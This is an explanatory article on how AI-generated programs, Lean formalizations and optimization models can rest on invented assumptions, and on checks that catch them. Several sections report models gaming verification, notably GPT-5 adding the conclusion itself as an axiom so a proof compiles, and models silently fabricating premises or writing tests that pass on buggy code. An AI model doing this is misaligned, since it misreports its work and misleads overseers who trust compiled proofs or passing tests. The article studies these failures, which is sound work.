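# Checking AI-generated plans and code for invented assumptions

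## How a program can run correctly on a premise nobody gave it

A large language model produces text, which can be a computer program. Many AI systems answer questions by having the model turn a request in ordinary language into a plan or program that other software carries out. For arithmetic and data work, that software is usually an interpreter, which executes code line by line. For logic and scheduling problems, it may be a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The user receives the computed result, often with a few sentences of explanation from the model.

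An interpreter runs code without access to the conversation behind it. If the model has written in a number that the user never supplied, the code runs just as it would with the right number. The outcome is usually a *silent error*, a wrong result delivered without a crash, warning or admission of failure. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, found silent errors in 405 of the 580 runs in which one data-analysis system scored zero.

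### Handing the arithmetic to an interpreter

In 2022, models were usually guided through multi-step problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in prose and does the arithmetic along the way. Models often set a problem up properly and then miscalculated. That November, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same remedy, in which the model writes its reasoning as Python code and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. In one PAL example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes one line each for the money, the number of bagels and the price, then a line that multiplies and a line that subtracts. Python does these two calculations and returns 8.

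Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using OpenAI's Codex model. Codex solved 65.6% of them with prose reasoning and 72.0% with programs. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, prose reasoning fell to 23.1% and programs to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 prose answers they checked, the reasoning was nearly identical to the reasoning for the original question, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in arithmetic rather than in understanding. When Codex had to predict its program's output itself, without an interpreter, it solved 23.2% of the original questions.

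Those early systems typically wrote one program and ran it once. Current systems are often *agents*. An agent is a model that plans and carries out several steps with tools such as a code interpreter, a file system or a database. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, divide the work of a data agent into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair, and the agent can return to any of these as results come in. They write a run as a sequence:

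(*a*₁, *o*₁, *D*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂, *D*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *D*ₙ), *R*

Here *a* is an action such as a database query, *o* is what the agent observes afterwards, *D* is the state of the data after the action, and *R* is the finished product. Each action depends on everything before it, so a false premise that enters at the second step becomes an input to every later step. The *execution trace* is the record of the inputs a program or agent read, the operations it ran, and the intermediate values and outputs it produced.

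### What running the code settles

A missing bracket or a misspelled variable name stops the interpreter with an error message, which an agent can use to repair the code. The interpreter also does the arithmetic correctly. Gao and colleagues claim a guaranteed accurate answer "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps", and most of the remaining difficulty is in predicting those steps correctly.

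*Formalization* is the translation of a request in ordinary language into logic, equations or code. A formalization is *faithful* if it keeps the meaning of the request, adding and dropping nothing that matters. Running it cannot test whether it is faithful, because the interpreter never receives the original request.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions that their method had failed on TAT-QA, a collection of questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program had put a wrong value into a variable, in 33% it followed a wrong procedure, and in 15% it did both. They judged the last 5% to be correct answers after all. None of the failures were put down to arithmetic slips. The wrong values were mostly figures that the model took from the material when it needed different ones. A figure that the material does not contain is a different problem, since careful reading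 cannot supply it.

Leaving out part of a request does as much damage as adding to it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists errors from ordinary business and clinical work that still produce the expected kind of number: a database query that runs cleanly but groups the records by the wrong key, a report that counts all transactions when the regulator wanted only those in one jurisdiction, and a group of patients selected by date of visit when the question concerned date of diagnosis.

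Stronger models make fewer such errors, but these can still account for all of their failures. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave a frontier agent 18 tasks that required it to build factory simulations, ranging from single machines to published production lines. It built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. The other 15 attempts all produced simulations that ran but gave wrong answers, and comparison with reference models was the only check that caught all of them.

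### Thirty shelves of crates

Take this request: "A warehouse has 30 shelves of crates. A van holds 12 crates. How many trips?" A model might write:

```
shelves = 30
crates_per_shelf = 4
van_capacity = 12
trips = math.ceil(shelves * crates_per_shelf / van_capacity)
```

The last line multiplies 30 by 4 to get 120 crates, divides by 12, rounds up if necessary, and returns 10. The user supplied the 30 and the 12, but the 4 has no source. If the shelves hold 5 crates each, there are 150 crates, which make 12.5 van loads, so the right answer is 13. Booking ten trips would then leave 30 crates behind.

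*RealFin* (2026), which tests models on financial questions with a needed condition removed, describes the mistake in logical terms. In a well-posed question, the premises together entail one conclusion. If a necessary premise is missing, the rest no longer entail any particular answer. A model that answers anyway has in effect chosen one of the many complete situations that fit the remaining premises and answered for that one. In the warehouse, with *c* crates on every shelf, the number of trips is 30*c*/12 rounded up. The program used *c* = 4. The formula itself also assumes something the user did not say, that every shelf holds the same number of crates.

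The 4 is an *unstated assumption*: something the program treats as true that the request does not say, where another choice would also fit the request but change the program's behaviour. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a similar formal definition. The 4 is also an *invented assumption*, which is an unstated assumption about a matter of fact that neither the request nor the data states or implies. An invented assumption can be true by luck. If the shelves do hold 4 crates, the program's answer is right and there is no silent error, but the user has no more reason to trust the answer than if the assumption were false.

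The narrower term is needed because no program can avoid unstated assumptions. The user did not specify whether this one should return a bare number or a sentence, or what it should do if a later user enters a van that holds zero crates. Someone has to make these design choices to write the program, and a bad one can still cause trouble. But competent programmers would make them differently, and no fact about the warehouse would prove any of them wrong. The number of crates per shelf is different because a person could settle it by counting.

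Common knowledge makes it harder to separate given premises from invented ones. One of the PAL examples asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes chairs, tables and fridges, and the program counts the cauliflower. The question never states that a cauliflower is a vegetable, but readers are plainly expected to know this, so the premise is implied and the program has invented nothing. The same is true of rounding 12.5 trips up to 13. An eight-hour working day is harder to classify, because it could be common knowledge or an invention depending on whose working day it is.

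In an ordinary coding bug, every premise is correct but the procedure is wrong. Suppose the user does supply the figure of 5 crates per shelf, but the program rounds down where it should round up. It returns 12 and leaves six crates behind. With 4 crates per shelf, the same bug would go unnoticed because 120 divides evenly by 12. An invented number can therefore also hide a mistake that the true number would expose. Now suppose the model uses the variable `crates_per_shelf` without ever giving it a value. The interpreter halts and reports that the name is not defined. For the person with the van, this crash is more useful than an answer of 10 because the error message identifies the missing quantity.

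A model that meets a question like this has better options than inventing a number. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort the possible responses into five kinds, and in training they reward each kind differently:

| Response | On the crates question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Active elicitation | Ask how many crates a shelf holds | 1.0 |
| Conditional formulation | Give the formula, 30*c*/12 rounded up | 0.6 |
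| Abstention | Decline, because a number is missing | 0.3 |
| Explicit assumption | "Assuming 4 per shelf, 10 trips" | −0.3 |
| Silent hallucination | "10 trips" | −1.0 |

The ranking is a judgement about what helps a user. Its penalty for an openly declared assumption is debatable, because a reader who sees "assuming 4 per shelf" can correct it in seconds.

Models may fill such gaps partly because of how developers train them. If training uses only problems that have answers and rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no practice in noticing when no answer exists. Tong and colleagues tested models on 274 problems with a premise removed or altered, using a score that rises as a model's responses move up the table. After answer-only training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, dropped from 22.81 to 8.66, and the larger Qwen3-14B dropped from 29.20 to 5.29. Llama 3.1 8B, however, rose slightly,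 from 3.28 to 6.18. Even when a model recognizes while reasoning that a question lacks information, it may still finish with a definite answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026).

The crates question is artificially simple, and a strong current model might well ask for the missing number. But in an analysis several hundred lines long, an invented value like `crates_per_shelf = 4` is one line among many that look the same.

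### Why tests pass

Programmers usually catch mistakes by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what they expect. A test of the crates program might use 30 shelves and a van for 12 and expect 10 trips. But if the test's author took the 10 from the program, or worked from the same request and filled the gap with the same 4, the test passes even if the 4 is wrong. Further tests that expect 20 trips for 60 shelves and 5 trips for 15 also pass, because they all depend on the same unchecked number.

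AI systems now write tests as well as programs, which makes it more likely that a program and its tests rest on the same premise. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how much faulty code leads models to write "misguided" tests, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the fixed version. They took 318 methods (named blocks of code) from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes, and had 11 models write tests from both the faulty and the fixed code. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, whatever type of object stored them. The faulty version treated "abc" in one type of object as different from "abc" in another, and a model that had read this code wrote a test asserting that the two are different. Across the study, models given faulty code wrote more misguided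 tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug.

Their remedy is to have the model first write a description of what the method should do, and then write tests from that description alone. The code has to be removed from the prompt entirely, because adding the description did not meaningfully reduce the effect when the code was still there. This can work where a method's name and surroundings reveal its purpose. It would not help with the crates program, because a description of the program's purpose would not include the number of crates on a shelf.

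Tests can also contain invented premises. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that, of 100 invalid tests written by models, 28% required behaviour that the task description never requested, and 15% were based on a misunderstanding of the logic it described. A correct program may therefore fail a test because of an assumption in the test.

### The missing answer key

A test can only be as good as its expected output, which has to come from an *oracle*. An oracle is any source that gives the correct output for an input, such as a labelled answer or a reference program. Software engineers have worried about where to find one since the 1970s. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the subject using 694 publications. They define a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", but note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A *specification*,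 meaning a statement of what a program should do that is complete enough to judge its output, would be a good substitute, but most testers in industry do not have a formal one. The crates request is not a specification, since it gives no grounds for preferring 10 to 13.

Some programs have no known answer to check against. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on software that people write "to determine the answer in the first place". Most questions that people ask an AI system are like that. Researchers can score a model on a benchmark because someone has already worked out the answers, but a business that already knew the number of trips would not have asked. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* that reference programs and test suites for generated code are often unavailable once a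 system is in real use. Without knowing the right answer, people can still tell that almost any program that crashes has gone wrong, but an invented assumption doesn't cause a crash.

Even when a reference exists, it may be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent model a robotised welding workshop from a published study, once in their own simulator and once in ordinary code. Comparing the results with the published model exposed an error in that model, which experts had built. Once the error was corrected, the agent's models agreed with the published one to within 1%.

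### What a checker can look at instead

Without an oracle, a checker has to rely on indirect evidence, which can lead it to pass a bad program or flag a good one. A *sound check* never flags a faithful program, though it may miss unfaithful ones. Valentin and colleagues use "sound" in this sense. Barr and colleagues instead call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it never rejects correct behaviour.

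One source of evidence is a *consistency check*, which compares several of a model's outputs with each other, without an oracle. If the model answers the crates question ten times and some programs return 10 while others return 13, they cannot all be right, and the disagreement can be traced to the number of crates per shelf. If all ten programs use 4 crates per shelf, they agree and the check finds nothing.

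A checker can also test a single program with a *probe*, a deliberate change to its inputs that shows whether its output responds as the request implies. Doubling both the number of shelves and the capacity of the van should leave the number of trips unchanged. A program that used its own fixed van capacity instead of the user's would fail this probe. The crates program passes, and it would pass with any number in place of the 4, because the relation holds whatever the shelves contain.

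The execution trace is more promising because it shows that 30 and 12 came from the request and that the calculation also uses a 4 that came from no input. That is a reason to ask about the 4, though a legitimate constant, such as the number of months in a year, would look much the same.

A reviewer can also ask the model what it assumed, and it might list the crates per shelf at the top. But its answer is also generated text, so it can leave things out or misdescribe the code. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, the analysis excluded trial accounts according to the written rationale, but the query that ran included them.

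The remaining source of evidence is people who know the subject. A warehouse manager reading the program may object to the 4 in the second line because the shelves hold five. The other kinds of evidence can at most cast doubt on the 4, so someone still has to supply the correct number.

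## Logic problems in which the model adds its own axioms

Logic puzzles are a convenient place to look for invented assumptions because the puzzle's author supplies the premises, so a checker can look in the text for the source of each premise in the formal version. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 such problems to OpenAI's GPT-5 and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a formal language, and prove the conclusion true or false. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

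### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, software that checks proofs written in a formal language. It treats a statement as a type, like the labels that mark values as whole numbers or text in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. A small core program called the kernel checks a proof by *type-checking* it, which means confirming that the object has the type its author declared. If it does, the statement follows from whatever assumptions the file contains.

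Those assumptions enter the file as *axioms*, statements that the author declares true without proof. Suppose a text consists of the sentence "The cat is blue", and someone asks whether the cat is nice. Lean accepts this answer:

```
axiom CatIsNice : Prop
axiom h : CatIsNice
theorem goal : CatIsNice := h
```

The first line introduces a proposition, the second declares it true under the name `h`, and the third proves it by citing `h`. The proof is valid, although the text gives no reason to think the cat is nice. Lean has no access to the text, just as the Python interpreter had no access to the question about the crates.

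Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, so it accepts even absurd ones. An example in the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* declares a falsehood true and then proves that 2 = 5. Lean does record which axioms a proof uses, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. This is a good check in ordinary mathematics. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to spot. In a translated puzzle, however, every premise is an extra axiom, and the list does not distinguish invented premises from genuine ones. Someone still has to compare the list with the puzzle's text.

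### Four kinds of unfaithful translation

Kim and colleagues sort unfaithful translations into four categories. The examples below use the text "The cat is blue. If someone is blue, then they are nice."

| Category | What goes wrong | Example of a faulty axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | An axiom or the theorem changes the meaning of its sentence | "If someone is nice, then they are blue" |
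| Fabrication | An axiom has no source in the text | "The cat is nice" |
| Omission | A premise, or a condition inside one, goes missing | "Everyone is nice" |
| Contradiction | The axioms cannot all be true | "The cat is not blue", alongside "The cat is blue" |

Mistranslation also includes confusing "all" with "some" or swapping one name or property for another. Much of that part of the list comes from research on people, including an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations that students wrote. Fabrication is the closest match to an invented assumption, but an omission can also add content, because dropping a condition such as "if someone is blue" makes the axiom stronger than the text. A contradiction lets a model derive the most, because any statement follows from it.

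Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as unfaithfulness that lets a proof compile when a faithful translation would not have. (A Lean file compiles when it passes Lean's checks.) The definition excludes those of these errors that prevent a proof, such as when a model reverses a rule and then gets stuck. It concerns only outcomes, so nobody has to establish what the model intended.

### One pass, two stages and two directions

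The researchers used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each FOLIO problem has the answer true, false or uncertain, where "uncertain" means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. The Multi-LogiEval problems have yes or no answers. The researchers ran every condition three times and let the model revise its code up to three times after error messages from Lean.

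In the one-pass setting, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In the baseline condition, it chose its own answer. In the "directed" condition, the researchers ran each problem twice, asking once for a proof that the conclusion was true and once for a proof that it was false. The model could report failure instead. For the "nudged" condition, they kept this setup but added a hint that a "straightforward literal translation" might not be enough and removed the example in which a model reports failure, to see whether this would lead a model to distort the premises.

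The two-stage setting separated translation from proof. In the first stage, the model wrote only the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. In a second call, the model was given this file and the English text, and told to fill in the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. But it returned a complete file rather than just the proof, so it could still change them.

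This design gave the researchers three warning signs:

- **A wrong answer.** The proof compiles, but the answer differs from the dataset's label. This sign needs an oracle.
- **Proofs in both directions.** One run proves the conclusion true and another proves it false. A single consistent set of axioms cannot support both proofs, so either the runs used different axioms or the axioms contradict each other. This is a consistency check and needs no oracle.
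- **A change between stages.** The axioms or theorem in the second file differ from those in the first. A simple program can find this by comparing the two files, again without an oracle.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then sorted the flagged cases into the four categories. The researchers reviewed 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed six errors and wrongly marked some logically equivalent wordings as errors.

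### Little sign of gaming in one pass

About 98–99% of GPT-5's one-pass files compiled, compared with 87–97% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the condition. In the baseline, both models correctly answered 85–87% of the FOLIO problems and 70–72% of the Multi-LogiEval problems.

The models answered "uncertain" too often, whereas they would rarely have given that answer if they had been inventing axioms to force proofs through. On FOLIO they gave it for 43% of the problems, although it was right for only 34%, and on Multi-LogiEval they gave it for about 27%, although it was never right. When they answered true or false, they were right 94–98% of the time. When they were asked to prove the wrong direction, they mostly reported failure.

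The nudge may have had some effect. The judge examined 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs and traced 29 to unfaithful translations, 17 of 49 in the nudged condition and 12 of 75 in the other two combined. These numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of systematic gaming in the one-pass runs.

The judge called the other 95 translations faithful, but a valid proof from a faithful translation should not lead to a wrong answer. When it seems to, the label may be wrong, the premises may contradict each other, the English may be ambiguous, or the judge may have missed an error. All of these occurred in the study, so the 95 verdicts are weaker evidence of good translation than they appear.

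Running both directions revealed several faults in the problems themselves. Each model proved both directions for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems per condition, but eight FOLIO problems contained errors. In one story, a premise places James at work in the lab and the next premise denies it, so any conclusion follows from even a faithful translation. With those eight excluded, the only remaining cases were four from GPT-5 in the nudged condition. A Multi-LogiEval question asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that it was sunny and that Alex did not get sunburnt. The answer is yes if the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?" and no if it means "did Alex get sunburnt in sunny weather?"

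The one-pass checks can easily miss a fabricated axiom. Suppose a conclusion is true but hard to prove, and the model adds it as an axiom. The answer matches the label and the attempt to prove the opposite fails, as it should, so neither warning sign appears. The researchers also sampled correct answers to look for such cases, but they relied on the same judge to find them.

Trying to prove two incompatible things works better when a problem has many possible answers. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to look for proofs of several answers to the same mathematical problem. If the problem has one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. Their example asks how many children can share 12 candies if each child gets 4. The formal version left out the 4 and required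 only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted proofs for both 3, the right answer, and 6.

The method flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 frontier model, had formalized, and 6.1% of the statements from smaller open-weight translators. Lin and colleagues gave the 225 flagged statements from the smaller translators to two other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both judged 17 of them faithful, then reversed all 17 verdicts when told that two answers had passed. The formal check had found errors that two recent models missed when they only read the statements. Passing the check doesn't prove that a translation is correct, because a wrong statement may still allow only one answer, or the prover may fail to find the second.

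### The axioms that appeared between stages

Separating the stages reduced accuracy to 59–76%. On FOLIO problems whose right answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 gave a definite answer 90 times over three runs, compared with 13 in the one-pass baseline. DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55.

In 107 of GPT-5's 909 two-stage runs, the second file contained an axiom that the first did not. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge classified the other 105:

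| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| World knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| An invented claim, with no basis in the text or common sense | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

The 59 cases at the top work the same way as the three-line cat proof, but in a longer file. The 105 additions came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without, so GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort, after a proof without them failed.

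The set-up may have encouraged GPT-5 to add axioms. The one-pass baseline prompt included a worked example with no proof and the answer "Uncertain". The second-stage prompt asked for a valid proof and showed only a successful example, though "Uncertain" remained an allowed answer. The second stage also had no way to send a poor translation back for repair. GPT-5 made the 107 additions when asked to complete a proof from a fixed file, and it might add axioms less often in a system that lets it return the file.

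Comparing stages works well for additions of this kind, and Lean's tools include a strict version of it. The Lean Language Reference recommends a program called `comparator` for checking proofs that may be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A trusted person first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statements without proofs. The program then accepts a solution only if its statements match the challenge exactly and its proofs use no axioms outside a permitted list. If that list contained only the first-stage premises, `comparator` would reject an added axiom. But if the challenge file misstates the problem, `comparator` still requires solutions to match it.

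Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors were of that kind. It changed the axioms between stages in only two runs. When its answers were wrong, the mistake was in the first translation, so both files contained it and comparing them did not reveal it.

One FOLIO problem, Case 177, shows both patterns. A premise is "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo", and the conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A proof needs a bridging rule that the text doesn't state: whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held won the most medals at that event.

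GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. It could not connect them, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom. The comparison revealed the added axiom. GPT-5 still answered "Uncertain", so the proof would not have misled someone who read only the answer. But a system that counted compiled proofs would have recorded a success.

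DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof then took one step, and the answer, True, matched the label. Neither the comparison nor the judge flagged a problem. Most English speakers would also take "in Tokyo" to mean the Games held there, but the proof no longer depends on where the last Games took place.

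In Case 41, a one-pass problem, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated this with the predicate `Adores`, and its reasoning mentions designs "adored by Max". The reasoning ended at "uncertain", but the model's final answer was True, and the correct answer was False. Only the mismatch between the final answer and the label flagged the case for review, and the judge then passed the translation as faithful.

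### When the missing premise is common sense

The 17 additions of world knowledge are the hardest to judge. A model that writes down the Olympic bridging rule would seem not to have invented an assumption, by the same standard under which a program was allowed to count a cauliflower as a vegetable.

Logic exercises, though, often test whether the solver can ignore outside knowledge. In FOLIO, adding a plausible premise can change the answer to many problems from "uncertain" to "true" or "false". Adding world knowledge was the most common fault among the 29 unfaithful translations that led to wrong one-pass answers, occurring in 11 of them. The right answer was "uncertain" in 7 of those 11.

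FOLIO is inconsistent about whether a solver may add common-sense knowledge. Case 177 is labelled True, but a solver can reach that answer only by adding the bridging rule. A model that never adds common sense gets this problem wrong, but always adding it leads to wrong answers on some of the uncertain problems. Some of what the judge recorded as unfaithfulness is therefore disagreement over how much unstated knowledge a reader may add.

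In practice, the form of an added axiom probably matters more than its label. A reader can examine a general rule about places and events and accept or reject it. If the axiom only restates the conclusion, the reader still has to answer the original question. A system could reasonably allow general rules if it listed them separately from axioms taken from the text, and refuse restated conclusions outright.

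### Claims about a program that already exists

A puzzle's text is all there is, so a premise missing from it can only be a matter of interpretation. Claims about an existing program are easier to settle, because the code is there to consult. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had an agent running on Google's Gemini models answer questions about code, and then checked its explanations formally. They split a correct explanation into two conditions:

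code semantics ⇒ agent's claims
agent's claims ⇒ the property in question

The first condition requires the claims to be true of the code, and the second requires them to be enough to justify the answer. To test the second, a model turned the agent's prose into facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. For a bug in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value, the facts might state that the variable has no value at one line, that its contents pass to another line, and that the program uses them there. A Datalog engine then checked whether the bug followed from the facts.

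The agent ran five times on each of 20 such bugs, and people judged 88 of its 100 explanations valid. The engine confirmed 36 of those 88, covering 13 of the bugs, and none of the 12 invalid ones. Most of the unconfirmed explanations failed because the translating model left out facts that were in the prose.

In another test, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the check caught 6 of those errors. In one pair, the first version called `has_value()` on a message and the second called `IsEmpty()`. The agent declared them exact opposites, citing "common C++ programming patterns". But one function reads a flag and the other tests whether the message has a size of zero bytes, so the two versions would give different results for a message that is present but empty. The agent made the same mistake when the researchers gave it both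 definitions.

The code itself was enough to refute this invented assumption, but the engine did not check the definitions. It treats functions with different names as different, which was enough here but makes it too strict elsewhere. It also rejected three equivalent pairs, including one where a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with a chain of `if` statements, so it is not a sound check.

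Checking the first condition, that the claims are true of the code, would make the most direct use of the existing program. Sistla and colleagues left this check to future work, though they name an existing analysis tool, CodeQL, that could extract the needed facts. Until someone adds it, a set of false claims that are consistent with each other could still pass.

### Tests on newer models

Later tests of frontier models have mostly used mathematics instead of everyday English. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines most of the terms, so a model has less need to write its own axioms, but it can still misstate the problem.

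*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make them invalid and had eight systems translate them into Lean. A faithful translation of an invalid step should be unprovable, so if Lean accepts a proof, the system has "silently corrected" the error. In one case, a single wrong type produced an error in the contradiction category from the logic problems. The system declared an unknown to be a whole number when it should have been any real number. No whole number satisfied the equation in the premises, so the premises were impossible and the false conclusion followed from them.

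Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made silent corrections less often than four smaller models trained specially for translation into Lean. Of those four, the one that did best on correct steps also made the most silent corrections on the three harder datasets, perhaps because its training had favoured statements that could be proved. The check is sound as long as the altered steps are invalid, and a panel of models judged that 97.8% of them were. It misses any change of meaning that leaves true steps true and false steps false, so a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

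Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how many translations compile without being faithful. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 compiled 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections. Error messages from Lean were the main reason for the gap. Across the versions of the agent tested, access to these messages raised the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points but the share accepted by only 27.2. Revising code until the errors stop, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did on the logic problems, evidently produces many files that compile but mistranslate the problem.

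The newest models tested did much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each, compared with 20.7% for its own translations without tools. A closer review of the 54 rejections found only 4 real translation errors. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, including on its own translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rates may be higher. Still, GPT-5's record on the logic problems is probably a poor guide to current models.

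It also changes what a flag from a judge is worth. If a fraction *e* of compiled translations are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of faithful ones and wrongly accepts a fraction *m* of unfaithful ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

If a checker rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually unfaithful when 30% of all translations are, but only 8% when 1% are. Zhang and colleagues found nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently even though Lean proofs showed that the two translations in each pair were equivalent.

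## Optimization models probed by changing the numbers in the problem

Many planning problems involve finding the best choice within limits, such as how much stock to order or which van should make which delivery. A language model usually solves one by writing an *optimization model* for a solver. The *decision variables* are the quantities someone can choose, the *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize, and the *constraints* are the limits. Probes suit these problems well because each number has a definite role, and we can work out mathematically how the best value must respond when that number changes.

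Suppose a market trader writes: "My stall has room for 100 plants, and I always sell out. I make $3 on each fern and $2 on each herb. What is the most I can make in a day?" With *x* ferns and *y* herbs, a faithful model is

maximize 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

Ferns earn more, so the best plan is 100 ferns, for a profit of $300. If the language model adds *x* ≤ 60, perhaps assuming that the supplier has only 60 ferns, the best plan becomes 60 ferns and 40 herbs. Profit falls to $260, so the invented assumption costs the trader $40 a day.

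The solver reports the status "optimal" both times, which means only that no values allowed by the program's constraints give a better objective. The solver treats an invented limit like any other, much as Lean accepts an added axiom. Two other statuses can reveal a mistake. "Infeasible" means that no values satisfy all the constraints, and "unbounded" means that the objective can improve indefinitely, as the profit would if the program left out the 100. An invented limit rarely causes either, because it removes some plans but usually leaves many others.

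### How often "optimal" answers are wrong

A program can give a feasible solution and still solve the wrong problem. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 190 retail planning problems that combine features such as shelf life, storage limits and substitution between products. In one, a retailer plans a year of weekly decisions for three products and five distribution centres. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that gave a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems, but only one program (0.5%) came within 0.01% of the correct objective value. Claude Opus 4.6's programs gave a feasible solution for 72.1% of the problems and the correct objective value for 22.6%.

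One trap in these problems is failing to set opening stock to zero, which can let the solver use unlimited free goods and bring the total cost close to zero. Another is the direction of substitution between products, which four frontier models reversed about 35% of the time in pilot tests.

Some of the gap may come from the benchmark itself. Lian and colleagues' sample prompt fixes the share of production that each distribution centre receives, but their reference formulation lets the solver choose it, so the scoring could mark a program wrong for following the prompt.

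Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, found a smaller gap on 561 expert-reviewed tasks. Five small models specially trained in optimization produced 458 programs that the solver reported as optimal, and 166 of these (36%) had the wrong objective value. Eleven general-purpose models produced 4,602 such programs, and 338 (7%) had the wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 10 wrong values in 522 such programs.

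Even at these lower rates, an "optimal" status can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had more "optimal" programs than GPT-5.5 (478 against 470) but fewer correct ones (442 against 447). Errors were also more common in the five tasks that call for column generation, a technique that adds variables as the search proceeds. In those tasks, 26 of the 41 "optimal" answers were wrong.

### Probing for missing constraints

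When nobody knows a program's correct output, software testers can use *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relation between several outputs instead of checking each output against an answer. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Doubling both the shelves and the van in the crates question was a test of this kind. It is difficult to find relations that are certain to hold. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, point out that testers often guess these relations, extract them from data or crowdsource them.

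ReLoop relies on a simple relation: if a program contains a constraint, a drastic change to the number in it should change the result. The language model first reads the problem and lists up to ten constraints that the program ought to contain, with the number behind each. The system then multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, solves the program again and calculates

*r* = |*z*′ − *z*| / |*z*|

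where *z* is the original best value and *z*′ the new one. If *r* is below 5%, the system treats the constraint as missing and asks the model to repair the program. Between 5% and 30% it notes the result but orders no repair. If *r* is 30% or more, or the changed problem has no solution, the constraint counts as present. A similar probe looks for costs and revenues missing from the objective.

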